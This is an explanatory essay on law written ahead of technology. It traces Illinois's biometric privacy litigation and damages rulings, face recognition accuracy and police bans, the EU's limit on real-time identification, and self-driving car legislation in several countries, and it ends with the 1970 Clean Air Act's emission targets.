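The consent rule suited a shopper at a till but was hard to apply to photo albums. In *Illinois Supreme Court Authorizes Biometric Lawsuits Without Any Allegation of Harm*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2019) pointed out that a photo service has no practical way to get consent from strangers who appear in its customers' pictures. The service can try to skip the faces of people who haven't consented, but its software has to analyse a face before it can tell whether the person has.

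The case Goldman was discussing began in 2014, when 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach scanned his thumb to collect a season pass at Six Flags Great America, an amusement park. Neither he nor his mother had received a written explanation or signed a release. Six Flags argued that he had suffered no harm. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entm't Corp* (2019), the Supreme Court of Illinois held unanimously that he didn't need to show harm, because the violation itself was enough. Six Flags later settled for $36 million.

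This made the law easy to use against employers, many of whom had replaced punch cards with fingerprint readers without ever asking workers to sign anything. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2023) cites a Reuters count of nearly 2,000 suits since 2017.

### How the damages multiplied

Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle hamburger restaurant and had to scan her fingerprint to use its computer system, according to Chief Judge Sykes of the federal appeals court in Chicago. White Castle did not ask for her consent until 2018. The federal court asked the Illinois Supreme Court whether the company had broken the law only at the first scan or at every scan.

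In February 2023 the Illinois court ruled four to three that each scan was a separate violation. The majority relied on the statute's plain meaning, under which a company "collects" or "captures" a fingerprint whenever it scans one. JD Supra noted that the same court had set a five-year time limit for claims two weeks earlier, and that together the two rulings greatly increased companies' potential liability.

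Take a worker who scans in and out of 250 shifts a year. That is 500 scans a year and 2,500 in five years. For a company with 9,500 such workers, roughly the number in Reuters' *White Castle could face multibillion-dollar judgment in Illinois privacy lawsuit* (2023), the two readings of the law give these totals:

| | One violation per worker | One violation per scan |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, negligent ($1,000) | $1,000 | $2.5 million |
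| 9,500 workers, negligent ($1,000) | $9.5 million | $23.75 billion |
| 9,500 workers, reckless ($5,000) | $47.5 million | $118.75 billion |

White Castle estimated that it could owe up to $17 billion. The majority acknowledged the problem, said trial judges could award less, and suggested that the legislature revisit the law. The court denied the company's request for a rehearing, with the same three justices dissenting, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Supreme Court Declines to Reconsider Privacy Act Per Scan Damages*. In 2024 White Castle settled for $9.4 million, almost exactly what the workers would have received at $1,000 each for a single violation.

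The multibillion-dollar figures were mainly useful as threats in negotiation. The first case to reach a jury was against BNSF, the railway that had secretly run genetic tests on its workers two decades earlier. In 2022 the jury found 45,600 reckless violations, one for each truck driver whose fingerprints the railway's contractor had taken. The judge awarded $5,000 per violation, or $228 million in total, but later threw out the award because damages were discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

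In 2024, about 15 months after the White Castle ruling, the Illinois General Assembly passed an amendment limiting repeated claims. Under the amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits one violation, for which that person can recover at most once. The amendment also allows people to sign releases electronically, an option the 2008 text did not mention.

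Legislators did not specify whether the 2024 amendment to Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) applied to suits already in court. Under Illinois law, changes to remedies apply to pending cases, but changes to people's substantive duties do not. At oral argument in the federal appeals court in February 2026, one judge remarked that "billions of dollars of consequences" seemed to depend on how the court labelled the change (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. Takes Up BIPA Amendment's Retroactivity*). On April 1, 2026, the court decided in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the amendment changed only remedies and therefore applied to pending cases. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that legislators had rewritten the section on damages and left the section on companies' duties unchanged.

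*Clay* is a federal court's reading of a state law, so the Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree. Even so, experts expect it to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). The court took the words "at most" to mean that a plaintiff might receive less than the full $1,000 or $5,000, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies, points out in *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. In autumn 2026 the truck drivers' claims against Union Pacific were still moving forward after the railway failed to persuade a court that its work for a public agency exempted it, according to Bilyk's *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit* (2026).

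Counting damages per person instead of per scan does little to limit the liability of a company with millions of customers. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) describes a class action over the way Apple's Photos app groups pictures by face. That $32.5 billion would pay $5,000 each to 6.5 million people, about half the population of Illinois.

Apple's case depends on who holds the data, which was hardly in question for Pay By Touch because it kept fingerprints in its own database. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *2023 Case Report* (2023), an Illinois court had earlier ruled that Apple did not possess the face and fingerprint data that unlock its phones because the data stayed on each customer's device. Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reported that Samsung won a similar case in August 2026 because users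 had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data. However, the face templates in Apple's Photos app can also reach Apple's cloud storage in encrypted form. On September 30, 2026, a judge held that encrypted cloud data still counted as Apple's, but removed one of the three groups of plaintiffs, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026).

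### What the Illinois law changed

Nobody has measured how many identity thefts the Act prevented, and the plaintiffs in the big cases rarely alleged that any had occurred. Its effect on products is easier to see. Google switched off face recognition in its Nest home cameras for Illinois customers, and Sony did not sell its Aibo robot dog there because the dog recognises its owners' faces. In 2022 Meta temporarily turned off some face filters in Illinois and Texas, though it denied that they identified anyone. In late 2025 Amazon added a feature to its Ring doorbells that recognises familiar visitors, but did not offer it in either state.

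In November 2021 Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system and said it would delete the templates of more than a billion people. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had turned the feature on. The company cited public concern and unclear regulation. The Illinois settlement had become final only months before, so it probably contributed, but Meta was also under pressure from regulators elsewhere.

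The Act's most valuable result may be the case against Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photos from the internet and sold police a tool for searching them by face. No such product existed in 2008. The ACLU sued under the Illinois law, and in 2022 Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide and not to sell to Illinois police for five years. Requiring consent is sensible here because Clearview had no relationship with the people in its database.

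The forecast behind the Act was therefore wrong about the main commercial use but right that companies would gather biometric data without asking. Because the drafters had regulated collection in general rather than payments, the rule protected people against uses that nobody named in the debate. The penalty, however, depended on the original forecast. A penalty of $1,000 per violation is modest for a shop that mishandles a customer's fingerprint once, but the drafters had not considered machines that scan the same person thousands of times or software that scans everyone in an album. Many defendants had used fingerprints only for payroll and could have complied with a one-page form. The Act can still reach uses that look harmless. Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool* reports a 2026 ruling that revived a suit over software for trying on glasses online, because the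 lower court needed more evidence on whether a health care exemption applied.

### Texas left enforcement to the state

A similar law took effect in Texas in 2009. It covers nearly the same identifiers. Companies must tell people and get their consent before capturing an identifier for a commercial purpose, but neither the notice nor the consent has to be in writing. The penalty is much higher, up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue.

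No Texas attorney general brought a case for almost 13 years. In February 2022 Ken Paxton sued Meta over photo tagging, three months after the company announced it would end the feature. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than twice what it had paid in Illinois. Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in May 2025, but the settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing, so the biometric share is unknown.

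The Texas money went to the state, and Facebook users there received nothing directly. But Texas avoided the many suits against employers, because a public official with limited staff had little reason to pursue a hamburger chain over its time clocks. Enforcement was also slower. Facebook had been scanning Texans' faces for about a decade before the state acted, and a less interested attorney general might never have acted. The threat of private suits probably influenced companies sooner, since the Illinois litigation began seven years before the Texas case and uncovered much of what Facebook had been doing.

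### Errors, and what happens when they become rare

Neither state's law stops the police from using face recognition. Several American cities considered whether to do so after 2018. Campaigners usually argued both that the technology made too many mistakes, particularly with dark-skinned faces, and that a government able to identify everyone in public would have too much power. As the software improves, the argument about mistakes gets weaker, but the concern about power grows because the government can identify people more reliably.

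Facial recognition software has improved a great deal. In a US government test in 1993, the best system failed to match 79 percent of pairs of photos of the same person when it was set to accept one impostor in 1,000. The figure fell to 20 percent in 2002 and 1 percent in 2006. Identifying a person by searching a large collection of photos took longer to become accurate. In searches of police photos by NIST, the federal standards agency, the best algorithm missed about 5 percent of people in 2010, 4 percent in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018. In 2025 the Japanese company NEC had an error rate of 0.07 percent in a NIST test with 12 million people.

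Averages can hide large differences between groups. In 2019 NIST found that, when comparing pairs of photos, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The most accurate identification algorithms showed much smaller differences, some too small for NIST to detect. NIST's best results also come from fairly good photographs, and a blurred still from a shop camera is much harder to match.

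Live facial recognition has also become more accurate in police use. At a 2017 football final in Cardiff, a police system raised 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live cameras and reported ten false alerts. Eight of the ten involved Black people, but ten cases are too few to measure bias reliably.

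Police can misuse face recognition even when the software is accurate. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software matched his driving licence photo to a poor image from a shop's camera. Reporters had found at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States by early 2025. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed not to arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result. The arrest rule addresses the officers' mistake of treating a lead as proof, so it remains useful however accurate the software becomes.

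The strongest case for the second argument is one in which the system worked. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him from pictures on social media and, he argued, used the metro's face recognition cameras to find and arrest him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. A lower error rate would not have helped him. Before such cameras, police needed thousands of hours to follow a thousand protesters home, and the amount of work involved protected people whether or not they knew about privacy laws.

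### City bans and their repairs

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition. In the ordinance, the city justified the ban by predicting that the technology would worsen racial injustice and "threaten our ability to live free of continuous government monitoring".

The wording turned out to cover the city's own phones. Many employees carried iPhones that unlocked by recognising the user's face, and the ban did not distinguish between verifying one willing person and searching a crowd. That December the city amended the ordinance to let departments keep products with built-in face recognition if they needed them for other reasons and staff did not use the feature. The mistake did little harm because the same legislators could correct it within seven months.

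The ban changed police practice, but not completely. *The Washington Post* found in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other police forces to run at least five searches for them since the ban, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which also had a ban, had made at least 13 such requests.

Other places reversed or loosened their rules:

- Vermont banned police use in 2020 and made an exception for investigations of child sexual exploitation a year later.
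- New Orleans banned it in December 2020, then allowed it for violent crimes in July 2022 as crime rose. Police there later received live alerts from a private camera network, which the new rules did not permit, and their chief paused the alerts in 2025.
- Virginia stopped local police from using it in 2021 unless the legislature approved. In 2022 it allowed approved software that scored at least 98 percent in a NIST test, with minimal differences between demographic groups.

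Virginia's reliance on error rates alone excluded only weak products, because the best algorithms had passed 98 percent accuracy years earlier. Legislators who objected to mass identification itself would have needed to limit its uses, for example by specifying which crimes justify a search or whether police may scan people who are not suspects.

### The European limit on live identification

The European Union's AI Act, which also contains separate rules for general-purpose models, limits uses. Since February 2, 2025, it has prohibited police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions:

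1. searching for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
2. preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
3. finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. The police then need approval from a court or an independent authority each time, though in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a ban without exceptions, but national governments insisted on some. The Act's explanation of the rule mentions biased results. It also mentions the feeling of constant surveillance and its effect on people's willingness to demonstrate, which would be reasons for the rule even if the technology worked perfectly.

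The ban remained in force in 2026. Its weakness is that it covers only "real-time" identification. The Act counts identification after a short delay as real-time, to stop police from evading the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it doesn't define "short". Police who search recorded footage later come under looser rules for high-risk systems. Those rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

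Hungary tested that boundary in March 2025, when its parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attendance was a minor offence punishable by a fine, so none of the three exceptions would cover live identification of the marchers. Civil liberties groups argued that the police system was fast enough to count as real-time. The prohibition would not apply if officers searched photographs of the march some days later, even though they could identify the same people.

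## What became of laws written for self-driving cars before they were on sale?

Several American states and European countries have written laws for self-driving cars since 2011. These laws mostly permitted a product that was not yet on sale, whereas city bans on face recognition restrict a technology that officials can already buy. Legislators expected self-driving cars within a few years and wanted to settle in advance who could operate them, on which roads, and who would pay after a crash. They relied on something close to a compliance forecast, because they assumed that manufacturers would soon meet conditions none could meet yet, but they did not require anyone to build anything.

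Self-driving cars may not have needed a law to permit them. While Nevada was considering the first of these laws, KNPR's *Hate Nevada drivers?* (2011) pointed out that a self-driving car should already be legal wherever no law forbade it. A statute could remove the remaining doubt and could also add new conditions.

Most of the laws now use a scale from SAE International, an engineering body, that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere a competent person could). As Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service, explains, the levels in between differ mainly in what the human has to do:

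- At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road all the time.
- At Level 3 the driver may look away, but must take over within seconds when the car asks.
- At Level 4 the car can bring itself to a safe stop without help, so it needs no driver, though it works only in certain places or conditions.

### What people expected

Forecasts from the years when the first laws were being written and amended were specific enough to check.

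| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Google's successor company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| August 2013 | Nissan | Several self-driving models on sale by 2020 | Nissan sold only driver assistance |
| September 2015 | Anthony Foxx, US transportation secretary | Driverless cars in use all over the world within ten years | By 2025 passengers could use them in a limited number of cities, mostly American and Chinese |
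| August 2016 | Ford | Large numbers of cars without steering wheels in taxi services by 2021 | The company Ford had backed to develop them, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
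| November 2017 | General Motors | Large-scale driverless taxi services in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
| November 2017 | Philip Hammond, UK finance minister | Fully driverless cars on British roads by 2021 | Permits for driverless passenger services became possible in May 2026 |

Brin's prediction of when the public could first ride was off by about three years. The predictions about scale were much less accurate, even though the people making them in 2016 had four more years of evidence than he did.

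Driverless taxis have since become a business. Waymo was operating in 14 American cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The ten largest fleets total at least 3,600 cars. California requires companies to report their trips, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, about 51,000 a day. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state between July and September, which was still only about 0.04 percent of all driving there.

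The product also differed from what legislators had pictured. They mostly had in mind a private car whose owner could read on the motorway, but company-owned driverless taxis spread instead.

### Nevada's definition

Nevada's law, passed in June 2011, required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for autonomous vehicles and create a driving licence endorsement for the people operating them. According to a briefing that Stinnesbeck prepared for the legislature, the state wanted to attract the industry while keeping the roads safe.

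According to the digest in *Nevada Autonomous Vehicle Legislation*, the Act defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself. *NRS 482A.020* (2011), in the Nevada Revised Statutes, defined artificial intelligence as using computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front and systems that park the car arguably do that, so owners of expensive ordinary cars might have needed the new licence endorsement. The definition of an autonomous vehicle was also too narrow, because it would have excluded a driverless shuttle that navigated by beacons instead of satellites.

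Stanford CIS (2011), a law school research centre, had welcomed the bill in April 2011 but with reservations about this definition. The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles was the first to correct it, announcing in its regulation that it would read the statute to exclude parking assistance, adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and similar aids unless the car could also do all the driving. In 2013 the legislature replaced the definition with one based on what the car can do. The new definition, in Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.025* (2014), covers technology able to drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator" and lists the same driver aids as exceptions. In 2017 legislators changed it again, to SAE Levels 3 to 5. The 2011 drafters could not have used that scale because SAE did not publish it until 2014.

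The mistake did little harm because hardly anyone had a car the law was meant for, the agency interpreted the wording sensibly, and the legislature fixed it within two years.

### California's permits

California's 2012 law left nearly all the detail to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which has made the rules much easier to correct. In 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to keep driverless heavy trucks off the roads, arguing that the 2012 law already gave the DMV enough authority, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

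California's first testing rules, in force from September 2014, required a trained driver in the seat and $5 million of insurance. In December 2015 the DMV proposed that cars sold to the public should also need a licensed driver, a steering wheel and pedals. Google, which had built a small car without any of these, objected strongly. The agency changed its mind, and from April 2, 2018 it allowed driverless testing and deployment. A company now needs one permit to test with a driver, another to test without one and a third to offer the cars to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether the company may charge passengers.

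In 2016, Uber ran self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a test permit, arguing that the cars were not autonomous because an employee in each was watching the road. The DMV cancelled the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber took them to Arizona, where the governor had issued a short executive order welcoming the industry. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The employee who was supposed to be watching the road had been looking at a phone.

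### The Cruise suspension

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, despite the fire department's complaints that the cars got in its way. A week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and it agreed.

On October 2 a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and made the taxi pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

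The DMV said that Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed that. A law firm the company hired concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. On October 24, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the safety of the cars and misleading information from the company. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. It later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

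I think the permit system worked here. The DMV could take the cars off the road without first proving a case in court. But it depended on Cruise for the evidence, and it had no formal power short of suspending a permit, so it had needed the company's consent to halve the fleet in August.

The California DMV's 2026 rules address the second problem. They let the agency restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must also report more about collisions and the miles they drive. The rules also allow driverless trucks over 10,001 pounds. Applicants will need up to 500,000 miles of testing and a safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough), according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way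 for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

Another change corrects the long-standing assumption that every car has a driver. California police issue traffic tickets to drivers, so officers in San Bruno who stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn in September 2025 could not issue one. Since July 1, 2026, officers can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", to which the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains.

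### Are the permitted cars safer?

The best comparison with human drivers uses insurance claims. In a study published in December 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with those of human drivers in the same areas, using a baseline of more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. Human drivers would have produced about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the distance Waymo covered. Waymo had nine property damage claims, or 88 percent fewer, and two injury claims, or 92 percent fewer.

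Waymo helped write the study, and two injury claims are a small number, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The study is much weaker evidence that California's rules made the cars safe. The low claim rate mainly reflects Waymo's engineering, since Cruise held the same kinds of permit and some of Waymo's miles were in Arizona, where it needed no comparable approval.

Newer figures are less useful for comparison with human drivers because they include any contact, however slight, and people seldom report a scraped bumper to the state. Hubbard reports 201 Waymo collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or six per million miles, down from 291 in the previous quarter. The decline is still encouraging, and regulators can see it only because they require collision reports.

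### Germany's two laws

Germany passed two laws on self-driving cars before there were any to approve. The 2017 law allowed Level 3 cars, in which the driver may turn away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without delay. It also required the car to record whether the person or the system was driving. The 2021 law allowed Level 4 cars to operate without a driver in areas the authorities have approved, as long as a "technical supervisor" can switch the car off remotely.

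The 2017 law called for a scientific review after the end of 2019. No Level 3 car was on sale by then, so there was no experience to review. Manufacturers also needed technical approval standards, which did not exist internationally until 2021. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approved the first system, from Mercedes-Benz, in December 2021 and later approved one from BMW.

Those two manufacturers are the only German carmakers to have had Level 3 production systems approved. Both announced in early 2026 that they were dropping the feature because it cost too much and few customers wanted it. There have also been few approvals under the 2021 law. The first, in November 2022, allowed Mercedes cars to park themselves in one garage at Stuttgart airport. The Bundestag's Wissenschaftliche Dienste concluded in May 2026 that neither Level 3 nor Level 4 had reached German roads in significant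 numbers. Much of the activity is still testing. For example, the KBA recently gave Momenta, a Chinese company, permission to test driverless taxis in cities nationwide, according to AEE Mobility's *Momenta Receives Nationwide L4 Testing Approval from the German KBA*.

German industry blames regulation for part of this. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry association, complains that officials check the same technical evidence twice and that a full inspection every 90 days is disproportionate for cars that constantly check themselves for faults. The studies and companies the parliament's researchers consulted mostly cited the lack of common international rules instead, which keeps a manufacturer from selling enough cars outside Germany to cover its costs. These complaints may be fair, but Mercedes and BMW had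 approval and still found few buyers, a problem that amending the traffic code would not have solved.

### A speed limit that officials raised

Mercedes had been waiting for an international standard, UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021. It covered systems that keep a car in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The maximum speed was 60 km/h, so in practice drivers could use these systems only in traffic jams. In June 2022 the member governments agreed to raise the limit to 130 km/h and permit automatic lane changes from January 2023.

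The difference is larger than it sounds. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed:

d = v² / 2a

Here v is the speed and a is the rate of braking. With firm braking of 5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h, so its sensors have to detect obstacles nearly five times as far away. Handing over to the driver is also harder at the higher speed. The regulation gives a driver who does not respond at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. In ten seconds the car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

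Starting with a low speed limit meant that any early mistakes would happen at low speed, and raising the limit later took nothing away from anyone. But governments had very little experience from customers' cars when they raised it. Honda had leased 100 Level 3 cars in Japan, and Mercedes had been selling its system for about a month. Governments must have relied mainly on track tests, simulation and the stricter technical requirements that came with the higher limit. Manufacturers did not hurry to use the higher limit. Mercedes's system reached 95 km/h in 2025, while BMW's stayed at 60 km/h.

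The UN forum that wrote Regulation 157 adopted rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) notes that this was a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true. The rules come in two texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. Neither text depends on a particular design or a single speed. A manufacturer must present a safety case and show that it has a system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026).

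Officials also had to search older regulations for provisions that assumed a human driver. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists 92 proposed amendments across 88 existing UN regulations to make them fit automated vehicles. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the new rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning and warned against treating them as proof that the technology works.

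### Britain's moving date

Britain passed its first law on automated cars in 2018. Under that law, an insurer pays the victim of a crash that an automated car causes and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The law applies only to models on an official list, which was still empty when Parliament passed a fuller law six years later.

The Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes a company, usually the manufacturer, responsible for how an authorised car drives. This "authorised self-driving entity", not the person in the car, bears primary responsibility for driving offences, according to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. Ministers hoped to have driverless cars on the roads by 2026. A year later, Auto Express' *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027* reported that the date had moved to the second half of 2027.

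In June 2025 the Department for Transport brought forward small pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026. It also issued a new forecast that the industry could create 38,000 jobs and add £42 billion to the economy by 2035. The part of the Act that allows permits for these services came into force on May 15, 2026. Restrictions on advertising follow on January 7, 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. Parliament had set the principles in 2024 and left ministers to bring them into force in stages, so the delay did not require a new Act.

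### The law Congress has not passed

In 2017 the US House of Representatives unanimously passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have let each manufacturer exempt up to 100,000 cars a year from federal safety standards, compared with 2,500 under existing law. The Senate's version never reached a vote, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*. Waymo grew anyway, because its cars kept steering wheels and pedals and so could meet the existing standards.

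A new SELF DRIVE Act appeared in January 2026. It would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the bill advanced in February by 12 votes to 11, after its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support. One dispute was over how far it should override state rules.

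Legislation for driverless trucks advanced more easily. In May the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 for a large transport bill that included a national framework for them. Manufacturers would have to show through a safety case that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The full House had not voted on the bill by early November, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026), an appeal from a campaign group that opposes it. Democrats then won control of the House. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the committee's likely new chairman, has said he will not start from scratch.

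Federal officials are meanwhile writing rules under their existing powers. In September the US Department of Transportation promised the first federal standards for how competently an automated vehicle drives (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) links this work to mishaps on the road. These officials can at least study cars that carry passengers every day, which the drafters of the 2017 bill could not do.

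### What the early laws achieved

There is little sign that passing a law early attracted the industry for long. Nevada gave Google its first test licence in May 2012, but none of Waymo's ten largest fleets is in the state, and Las Vegas got its first public driverless service, from Amazon's subsidiary Zoox, only in September 2025. The country's first public driverless service opened in Arizona, which had started with an executive order rather than a law. California has the two biggest fleets, although its rules were among the strictest. Companies probably cared more about where their engineers lived, the weather and the number of potential customers.

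The laws did more to clarify liability, at least on paper. Germany kept its ordinary rule that the keeper of a car must compensate victims even if nobody was at fault, so an injured pedestrian does not have to work out which piece of software failed. Insurers and manufacturers still have to settle how to divide the cost, and with so few cars in use, courts have had little chance to rule on this.

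California benefited mainly because its regulators became more skilled. By 2026 the DMV had spent more than a decade issuing permits, collecting reports and dealing with companies that challenged its authority. Its new powers address problems it had encountered in that work. Germany's officials had written more complete laws but had far fewer cars to learn from.

The early assumption that a human would be ready to take over has been hard to remove completely from the law. Nevada eventually allowed cars with no human driver, and California did so before any company was ready to offer a driverless service there. But Germany's testing rules still require that someone present can override the system at any time. Fischer (2025) described the problem this creates for a vehicle designed without a driver's seat, for which the proposed solution was to add a seat during the tests.

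Legislators had also distinguished self-driving cars from cars with driver assistance, and most people bought the latter. Nevada was right to exclude parking aids, but the same distinction left Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, outside the permit laws, although some owners treated it as though it could drive alone. In 2024 federal investigators identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part. They could act under general safety law, and Tesla had already recalled two million cars, but the statutes written for automation did not help. Britain's coming advertising restrictions are meant to keep drivers from mistaking driver assistance for self-driving.

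Driverless taxis still depend on people, who now work remotely. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026, about once every 200 miles. The kind of driving licence endorsement Nevada created in 2011 would not cover that work. The truck framework in Congress would count time spent monitoring a driverless truck as driving time, with the same limits on working hours that apply to someone at the wheel.

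## Has regulating ahead of a technology ever clearly worked?

The early self-driving car laws mostly left companies free to decide whether to build anything. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut their cars' main pollutants by about 90 percent within six years, although none had a proven way to do it. Its results make it the strongest case for regulating ahead of a technology. People still disagree about whether California's 1990 mandate for electric cars worked. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has apparently held, but armies may never have wanted such weapons much.

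### A 90 percent cut by 1975

The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines a technology-forcing standard as an emissions limit with a deadline that companies can meet only with equipment not yet in wide commercial use. The companies choose the equipment.

Congress had reason to be impatient with carmakers. The health secretary testified in 1967 that emission control tended to "meander along" until regulation pulled it forward, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. Senator Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor of the 1970 Act, said Congress would ask industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". He based the Act's target on public health, so the forecast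 that carmakers could meet it was little more than a hope.

The Act covered hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide from the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides from 1976. Most of the limits below, in grams per mile, appear in a 1973 U.S. Senate hearing record, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency*.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
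|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim federal limits for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for California, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original targets for 1975 and 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

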